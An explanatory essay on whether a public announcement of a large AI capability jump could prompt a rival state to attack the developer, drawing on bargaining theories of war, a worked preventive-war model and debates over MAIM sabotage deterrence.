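# Could announcing a major AI advance provoke an attack on its developer?

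## What is announced, and what kinds of attack are in question

Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly announce their progress, such as a new model or a scientific result, and foreign governments learn of it when the public does. Most of this news has no bearing on war and peace. However, some researchers in international security worry about the announcement of a capability jump, an advance much larger than rivals expected. A rival government might conclude that it was about to lose power permanently and attack the developer while force could still make a difference. Here, "developer" means the company or state project that builds the most capable systems, and "announcement" means any public disclosure of a capability by that developer or its government.

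Most writing on the subject treats the United States as the leader and China as the worried rival. Oscar Delaney does the same for simplicity in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, but points out that the reasoning applies to any pair of rival countries. He suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since it has no other way to compete in AI.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

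People commonly call an attack of this kind "preemptive", but scholars of war use the word more narrowly. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively when no strike is on the way but it would rather fight now than later, when it expects to be weaker. The textbook example of preemption is Israel's attack in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and the Israeli government feared what Iraq might do with one.

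The fear about AI is mostly preventive, since a model launch does not put missiles on alert. A rival might instead be alarmed by the power that the developer's country could hold in a year or in five, and by knowing that no promise made today would bind that country once it held that power (political scientists call this the commitment problem). One case is borderline. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. If the state also expected the rival to use that ability at once, its attack would be preemptive in the strict sense.

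The law of self-defence treats preemptive and preventive attacks very differently. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend that right to cases where an attack is imminent. The test they use dates from the British destruction of an American ship, the *Caroline*, in 1837, and requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". A preemptive attack can meet that test, but on the usual reading a preventive attack cannot.

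*A more secure world* (2004), a report by a United Nations expert panel, also says that a state may act first only if the threatened attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it, and the response is proportionate. Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, takes a minority view in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that a state may sometimes act before an attack is imminent, if its adversary is close to a position in which force would no longer be a realistic option. A government that wanted to justify an attack on an AI developer would probably make a similar argument. States have also acted despite the majority view. The war on Iran opened on 28 February 2026 with close to nine hundred strikes in twelve hours. American officials called it anticipatory self-defence against a nuclear programme, but according to Opinio Juris's *The Best Available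 Self-Defense* (2026), the UN Charter has never allowed that justification.

### How advances become public

The most familiar form of announcement is the product launch. On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, which is one kind of staged release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is largely a sales document, with prices and speeds, but it also reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Developers also publish research results separately, in papers.

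Launches come with comparisons against competitors and warnings about misuse. In *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, Gangwar (2026) relayed to general readers Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% on a demanding coding test, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic explains that people could misuse the model to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons, and that it has therefore added safeguards. Anthropic wrote this to explain to customers why the model sometimes declines a request, but an analyst in a foreign defence ministry can read it as a statement of the capabilities an American company now has.

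Developers give fuller information of this kind in system cards, the long technical reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September. In it, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. It saw nothing out of line with current trends in how much the model sped up Anthropic's own AI research.

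By early November that last assessment was changing, and the news came through other channels. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as the plausible cause. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team had spent 11 weeks reviewing company data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News reported the figure to the general public the same day in *Anthropic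 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Outside readers could not see most of the evidence behind the figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Readers disagreed about what the assessment implied. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on it, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the company's judgement that the new model had not crossed its line for automated research. Both are specialists who follow the company closely and share its language. A foreign intelligence service would lack the same evidence and have less reason to trust the company.

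Unlike an announcement, a leak is not the developer's choice. Leaked material on Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, described it as part of a new tier named Capybara, larger and more capable than the company's Opus models. A leak can alarm a rival as much as a launch can, and it gives the developer no chance to prepare.

### What a rival might fear

The worry is about systems more powerful than those in the November launch. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, but most that Kreps and colleagues use also require some autonomy, so that the system can complete work on its own. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, which Delaney defines as doing so in every strategically important domain.

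In an intelligence explosion, one route from AGI to superintelligence, AI systems that can do AI research help build better successors, which in turn build even better ones faster. A developer that reached this stage a few months before its rivals could turn a small lead into a very large one. METR's estimate is the closest thing to a public measurement of whether the process has begun, but it is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. A doubling of pace is well short of an explosion, but METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculates that if the acceleration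 compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The extreme case is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can deliver one, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, which would be very demanding technically. They still think a rival's perception of the threat could be enough to raise the risk of preventive action, whether or not the advantage is technically achievable. The size of the lead matters more than any milestone. In Delaney's account, a country that always stays nearly level with the leader is unlikely to lose its standing, even if the leader reaches superintelligence a week earlier.

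A rival can also try to close the gap by theft. A trained AI system consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers, so anyone who copies them has the system. Running it at scale still takes many advanced chips, so a thief with fewer chips would get less out of it.

### An attack on a company is an attack on a state

Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States, but a foreign government that used force against one of them there would legally be attacking the country. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains that the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an actual armed attack. The prohibition protects a state's territory, regardless of who owns the buildings on it. If a missile hit a company's data centre in the United States, the US government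 could therefore claim the right to respond with force. Cyber operations are less clear-cut, because lawyers disagree about how much damage one must do before it amounts to an armed attack.

Governments are also unlikely to see the companies as purely private. According to Patell and Guest, the US government already buys AI for military use, with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under a ceiling of $200 million, and its ties with these companies may become closer. Rivals may assume such ties exist even where they are weak. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

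Events in 2026 gave more support to that belief. In June, Anthropic claimed in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and said it would at first deploy the model "in collaboration with the US government". Gangwar recalls that government directives later led Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models for a time. A Chinese or Russian official who read both pieces of news would have some reason to think that Washington had a say in who used the models.

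### The range of attacks

"Attack" covers acts that differ enormously in severity, and also in how easily the victim can work out who was responsible.

| Form | What it involves | How easily the victim can identify the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying model weights or research secrets | Often difficult; the victim may never notice the theft |
| Covert sabotage | Damage that the attacker disguises as an accident or an ordinary crime | Difficult, and slow to prove |
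| Overt cyberattack | Large-scale disruption of computing that the attacker makes little effort to hide | Usually possible, though the accused state can deny it |
| Strikes on infrastructure | Military force against data centres or their power supply | Easy |
| General war | Fighting between the two countries' armed forces, with a risk of nuclear use | No doubt at all |

Espionage does not count as force and is routine between great powers. It belongs on the list because a government could use it instead of the other kinds of attack, and would rely on its spies to find out whether an announcement was true. Deterrence is weakest against covert sabotage. Kreps and colleagues observe that a large strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassinations could stay hidden, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify.

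Delaney sets out a similar scale that runs up to nuclear strikes, and he expects the more severe attacks to be much less likely. Rivals already routinely use cyberattacks against each other, but an open strike on another country's civilian AI projects would break with current practice. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, relies on threats of sabotage from the lower and middle parts of the scale. These milder methods may achieve less. Delaney counts an attack as significant only if it delays the developer by at least six months, and quiet sabotage might delay a well-protected company by only a few weeks.

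For an announcement to provoke an attack, the rival's leaders would first have to believe that the advance was real and that it threatened their country's independence, not just the sales of its technology companies. They would then need a feasible attack that would set the developer back far enough to change the outcome. They would also have to weigh retaliation, which could be catastrophic if it came from a nuclear-armed country. Finally, the announcement would have to increase what strategists call the first-strike incentive, the gain a state expects from attacking now instead of waiting. It may not do so if the rival's spies reported the advance months earlier, or if the rival expects to catch up within the year.

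## How an expected loss of power can make attack rational

The reasons states fight instead of making a deal help explain how an announcement could increase the incentive to strike first. War harms both sides, including the winner. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the damage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out this puzzle and two main answers, and much of the later theory builds on them.

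His example is two states dividing $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, if one state would win with probability p, both do better than fighting when that state's share is more than p minus its own costs and less than p plus the other side's costs, with costs measured as fractions of the total.

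Both sides would prefer a deal to war even if one were far stronger. If the first state had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth $70 to it and would leave the other side $10 worse off than if it gave up everything. The stronger state would get most of the money in a deal. In this theory, a country that is behind in AI and expects to stay equally far behind therefore has no reason to start a war unless something prevents a deal.

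### When states cannot judge each other's strength

One of Fearon's answers is that each government has private information about its own forces and determination, and reasons to lie about them. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could in principle compare what they know and agree on each side's odds of winning. But a state gets a better deal if it looks stronger than it is, and a state planning a surprise wants to look weaker.

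Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence and a recently reformed army, and had reason to think the Russians were overconfident, but it could not correct them. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

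A company that announces an AI breakthrough has a similar difficulty, since evidence detailed enough to convince a foreign government might also help that government's own developers catch up. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about war between people and AI systems, Goldstein writes that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure. Two governments trying to judge each other's AI would have the same trouble.

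Fearon also shows that, in his model, a statement that a state can make without sacrifice or risk does not change the chance of war. If a state's words affected how much its opponent demanded, it would always say whatever brought the smallest demand, so the opponent would learn nothing from them. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary discounted Russian warnings before most of them had arrived, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Actions that do involve sacrifice or risk, such as mobilising troops, are more informative because a bluffing state might not take them, but they can also bring war closer.

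Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that explaining war by private information alone gives a strange reading of some cases, including the start of the Second World War. If that explanation were complete, better information would prevent wars. But in the 1930s Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, hoping to satisfy him, and went to war after it had become more certain about him. A few days before the fighting began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". If Powell is right, an AI announcement could contribute to a war even if it was true and the rival understood it perfectly.

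### When a promise cannot bind

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both states know exactly how strong each is now and will be next year. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it would promise not to exploit its future strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

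A declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded. In Fearon's words, it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the American economy. A government falling behind in AI could reason the same way. It might not expect the leading country to attack, but still expect to lose every serious dispute with it for decades.

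Fearon finds the same fear among German leaders before the First World War. They worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

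Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to make attack rational. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer the declining state at least as much as the declining state could get by fighting. It can hand over everything in dispute today and promise further concessions later. But nobody will believe a promise to accept less in the future than the rising state could then win by force. If the most it can credibly offer is worth less to the declining state than war, the declining state attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything.

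For states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, his condition becomes simple. The declining state attacks if the expected fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of wealth that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of all wealth, for example, the declining state would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points in one step. Slower declines are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their bargain gradually.

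Two rivals cannot share a decisive strategic advantage, but the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is again the lack of a binding promise. Powell's argument about prizes that cannot be divided applies here. The two sides could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. However, the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its opponent forever, but only by spending so much on arms that a war to remove the threat looks cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An open-ended AI race could put similar pressure on a country struggling to keep up.

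### Shifts that rivals cannot see

In the simplest of these models, power shifts on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. If rivals could observe that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter it and there would be peace. When they cannot, a state may be tempted to complete its buildup in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to prevent. Knowing this, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

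A rival can see only part of a developer's work on AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the models inside it can do. If the developer announces a finished system, it is too late for the rival to deter that work by threatening to attack. But the rival may still have time to stop what the developer would do next with the system, particularly if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

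Uncertainty about future power can also restrain a state, because a government that only suspects it is in decline has less reason to gamble on a war than one that knows it is. Most models assume that governments know their future power in advance. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that they have to estimate it from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

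### Fear of a surprise attack

States can also attack because each fears that the other will strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper starts with two sides that each see some chance of a surprise attack. Each knows that the other is nervous and that a nervous state is more likely to attack, so each has more reason to be nervous. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two fully rational players who understood their situation. Fearon notes that Powell later argued it could not.

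The fear makes sense only if striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful deal can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that leaders have ever faced such an extreme case, even in 1914. More plausibly, an advantage in striking first leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

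Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another kind of power shift. A state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so becomes weaker by waiting. An AI announcement could create this problem if the advance threatened the rival's nuclear deterrent, a borderline case that Kreps and colleagues raise. The rival would have a reason to act early, and the developer's country, knowing this, would have a reason to act earlier still.

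### A worked example

A small version of Fearon's model of preventive war shows how these pieces combine. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's position. The declining state represents the worried rival, and the rising state represents the developer's country.

Everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it forever. The declining state would win a war now with chance p = 0.5. If it waits, its chance falls to p' = 0.2 in the next period and stays there. War lowers its payoff by c = 0.1. All payoffs are averages per period. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, the state values each period at nine-tenths of the one before, so the present period makes up 0.1 of the total value and all later periods together make up 0.9.

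An attack now is worth p − c = 0.5 − 0.1 = **0.40**.

If the state waits, the rising state can concede at most everything today, which is worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. From the next period on, the rising state has to offer only what its opponent could get by fighting at the worse odds, which is p' − c = 0.1 (or zero, if war would cost more than that). Waiting is therefore worth:

(1 − d) + d × max(0, p' − c) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = **0.19**

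Attack is worth about twice as much as the best peace available. This result depends heavily on how fast the state's chance of winning declines. If that chance fell by only 0.03 per period, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.47 − 0.1), or about 0.43, and the state would not attack. Attacking and waiting are worth the same when the chance falls by about 0.07 in one period.

A slightly higher cost of war makes little difference, because it lowers the value of fighting later almost as much as the value of fighting now. At c = 0.2, attacking is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.10. Above c = 0.2, the declining state expects to get nothing in the future, so the value of waiting stays at 0.10 while the value of attacking keeps falling. The two are equal at c = 0.4, and above that waiting is better.

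In this model, the risk of nuclear retaliation can make c very large. Suppose retaliation would do damage worth ten times as much as everything in dispute. A 3% chance of it would add 0.3 to c, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4, and any higher chance would rule out an attack. However, Fearon defines these costs relative to what a state could gain or lose, so the same destruction would mean a smaller c for a government that thought its survival was at stake.

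The limit of 0.4 also depends on how hard the rising state bargains later. In the example, it takes as much as it can. Powell's condition allows for a more generous offer, up to the point where the rising state would prefer to fight. If both sides have the same cost of war, the most generous offer raises the value of waiting to 0.37. Attacking, worth 0.40, is still better than waiting, but a cost of more than about 0.12 would now prevent it.

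### Adding the announcement

So far, the declining state knows that it is about to lose power and that an attack would prevent the loss. A real government would be unsure of both. Let q be the probability it assigns to the capability jump being real, and e the chance that an attack would stop the jump. A failed attack leaves the attacker fighting at the worse odds, p'.

If the jump is real, attack is worth 0.5e + 0.2(1 − e) − 0.1, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.3e. Waiting is worth 0.19, as before. If the jump is not real, attack is worth 0.40. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, because the state keeps its strength and can hold out for 0.4 in every later period. Weighing the two cases by q, attack pays when:

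q(0.1 + 0.3e) + 0.40(1 − q) > 0.19q + 0.46(1 − q)

Collecting the terms in q gives q(0.3e − 0.03) > 0.06. Dividing both sides by 0.3 gives **q(e − 0.1) > 0.2**.

| Situation | q | e | q(e − 0.1) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.396 | 0.420 | Wait |
| After it, while an attack would probably work | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.382 | 0.298 | Attack |
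| After it, when an attack would probably fail | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.292 | 0.298 | Wait |

Between the first and second rows, the announcement makes an attack slightly less attractive, because the rival now thinks a real jump, which it might fail to stop, is more likely. The announcement still leads to war in this example because it lowers the value of waiting much more, from 0.420 to 0.298.

The third row describes an announcement that comes too late for an attack to help much, perhaps because the developer has already spread its systems widely. The rival decides against attacking by a very thin margin, and would attack if it put the probability that the jump is real above 0.67. If e were 0.3 or lower, even certainty would not justify an attack. At e = 0.9, the rival would need to think only that the jump had more than a 25% chance of being real. A state with a very effective means of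 attack could therefore strike on weak evidence, and would run a high risk of hitting a developer that had made no breakthrough.

In practice, q combines several things a rival might not know. Patell and Guest list three: whether AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The rising state in the example always exploits its advantage, so a rival with some trust in American restraint would need stronger evidence before attacking. Waiting would also be more attractive than in the example if the rival expected to catch up later.

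### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include covert action. Every attack in it starts a war with a winner and a loser. Covert sabotage would have a much lower c, which makes it more tempting. But it would probably also have a lower e, and an attack with a low e may not be worth even a small risk of discovery.

The theory also leaves out accidents and mistakes. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes how a war could start from a false alarm, a mechanical failure or a misreading of the enemy's intentions, and he expected the danger to rise during a crisis. An announcement that put two countries' forces on alert could therefore raise the risk of war even if neither government expected to gain from attacking. Chance also limits how well any theory of this kind can predict a particular war. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary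 for war but not sufficient, and explaining a single case is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

The example also treats each country as if one person ran it, which leaves out domestic politics. Powell considers a government that shares power uneasily with a rival faction. If a victory abroad would improve the government's chance of staying in office, it may choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole. But a leader who would lose office after a failed attack has an extra reason for caution.

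Finally, the two states in the example face a single shift in power, and neither has a reputation to protect. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and may keep a promise they would rather break so that others will trust them later. Fearon accepts that repeated dealings can make a state's word more credible, but argues that they cannot help when the loser of one round might be permanently eliminated. Patell and Guest see a similar difficulty with AI. States usually enforce promises by punishing those who break them, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might have little punishment to fear.

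## The case that a visible breakthrough would invite attack

Some researchers think that a rival would have good reason to attack a developer that had visibly pulled far ahead. Reduced to its steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence could give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. That country could not bind itself to leave its rivals alone.
3. Its rivals would rather run a serious risk of war than live at its mercy.
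4. They could sabotage the project while it was under way, but perhaps not after it had succeeded.
5. A visible breakthrough is therefore the moment to act.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closest to defending the whole argument, though their purpose is to talk the United States out of a race. Many people who want America to build superintelligence first believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should also expect rivals to consider war. They do not try to show that either belief is true, so their argument does not establish how likely an attack is. It is still awkward for supporters of a race, because rivals would have more reason to stop the United States if the military advantage were as large as those supporters expect.

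### A lead that nuclear weapons could not offset

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only under two conditions. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because if progress were gradual, other countries could keep up by building their own systems. The new systems would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. At present, a weaker country can protect itself from a stronger one if it has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. In their example, the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, but it will not start a war in which it could lose a major city.

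*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects other writers' suggestions for how AI might remove that protection. It might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues leave the dispute open, but they point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike might make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

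Delaney thinks superintelligence would probably bring a decisive advantage. He expects a country that stays nearly level to keep its standing, so on his view the danger is greatest when one developer moves far ahead in a short time, as might happen in an intelligence explosion.

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, is more sceptical in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In his view, a country that built AGI would not gain dominance automatically. It would have to find valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which would sometimes prove unworkable. This objection applies more strongly to AGI than to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman accept part of it, allowing that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it built it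 first. On this view, an announcement of AGI would be less alarming than evidence that superintelligence was close behind.

### Why reassurance would be difficult

The commitment problem would undermine any American promise not to exploit a lead. Rivals would also remember how prominent Americans had said the lead should be used. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which he said could lead to an "eternal 1991".

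Neither man was speaking for the US government. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and leaders in Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to find the prospect of an eternal 1991 reassuring. If Amodei's company later announced a jump in capability, Russian and Chinese officials could interpret the announcement in light of his essay.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a promise not to build superintelligence at all. They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would most like both to hold back, because a race risks war and loss of control of the technology, and would race only for fear that the other was racing. Many people instead see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a promise not to build could hold if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman expect such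 checks to be feasible, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary civilian AI.

An agreement to restrict AI development has to come early, because inspectors can check whether a country is building something but not what its leaders will do with the power afterwards. Once a developer has announced a breakthrough, its rivals may conclude that it can only offer promises about how it will use that power, which inspectors cannot check.

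### Survival and the cost of war

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care most about their country's survival and security. They think such a government might still attack the United States, despite its nuclear weapons, because it might expect a limited attack to stay limited. They concede that full-scale American retaliation would threaten a rival about as much as American superintelligence would. But the rival could use cyber operations or conventional weapons, and Katzke and Futerman do not rule out small nuclear weapons. Since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, its nuclear retaliation would not be certain. A rival that believed a limited attack could remove the American lead might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

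The availability of less destructive weapons may make an attack more likely. A rival whose only option was a nuclear strike would probably do nothing, but one that can launch a cyberattack can hope for a mild response, or none.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument. A nuclear war could destroy the attacker within hours, while the loss of independence it fears might never come. Its leaders would have to be very sure of the danger from AI or of their ability to control the fighting. Rendall and colleagues share some of this doubt. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A 2025 RAND working paper they cite also put the risk of a preventive attack low.

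Rendall and colleagues still think a visible breakthrough could provoke an attack, and their example is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, knowing this could lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might run the same risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. However, the crisis is better evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war than that they will attack. Kennedy turned down proposals to bomb the missile sites, and the two sides settled the crisis with a bargain.

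### Sabotage and MAIM

If a rival did decide to act, it would have to do so early. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence gave the leading country a decisive advantage, the rival could no longer deter it, so the only useful time to attack would be before the project succeeded.

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this window of vulnerability, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter countries from trying. The three men consider sabotage relatively easy, and they present MAIM both as a policy and as a description of the position that the AI powers are already in.

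"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder. A worried government would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If those failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. These steps give a government options between accepting defeat and starting a war. They also give the developer's country several warnings, and so several chances to stop the project.

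The threat of physical attack is credible in one respect, because data centres are hard to hide and often easy to damage. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The attacks cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the episode is weak evidence about what a rival would do in peacetime. But according to Iranian state media, the attackers chose the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work, and a rival could easily say the same of an AI developer. It is much less clear whether such damage would delay a large developer for long.

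### Would MAIM prevent attacks or cause them?

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in a 2025 commentary that MAIM would itself be destabilising, and the comparison helps to explain the worry. A country with a second-strike capability can wait in a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later. Relying on sabotage gives a country less time, because the threat is most effective while the rival's project is vulnerable and may be worth nothing a few months later. The country would have to act on incomplete evidence, under more pressure each week.

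A company that expected sabotage would try to protect its work and conceal its progress. Rivals would then be less sure how far it had got and, if Debs and Monteiro are right, more likely to attack on suspicion.

Covert sabotage could also make war more likely, a drawback that Rendall and colleagues raise in discussing cyberattacks. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is one of the conditions under which Fearon's theory predicts war.

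Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered MAIM's critics in September 2025, arguing that deterrence is still the best option available. If rivals can already sabotage one another's projects, as the original proposal holds, then refusing to discuss it protects nobody. An escalation ladder that both sides understand might at least limit a dispute to covert sabotage, and a developer's country that expects interference might decide not to seek dominance at all.

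This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MAIM's proponents invented the danger, but the pressure to act early remains, and an announcement could increase it. Suppose a government has warned that it will sabotage any bid for dominance, and a foreign company then announces a system that seems to be one. The government must now act or show that its warning was empty, while its citizens and allies watch. If nobody has defined a bid for dominance precisely, a launch meant for customers might appear to qualify.

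### Why it matters that others can see the breakthrough

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions to their conclusion. A country could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. They think a project of the necessary size probably could not be kept secret.

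A public jump in capability would weaken all three protections at once. Leaders who had paid little attention to AI would hear about it from their advisers and newspapers. It would also reveal some of what the developer had kept secret. A rival that had expected to win, or at least to stay close, would learn that it was further behind than it thought. This last effect may matter most, since Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that a developer is safest from attack in a close race, when its own victory is far from assured.

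Rendall and colleagues also think that a country would be especially likely to risk a nuclear war if it were evident that the other side's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. In their view, an attack has so far seemed unlikely because superintelligence is still theoretical. Without concrete evidence of it, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency is dangerous in other ways, but it may reduce the risk of preventive war.

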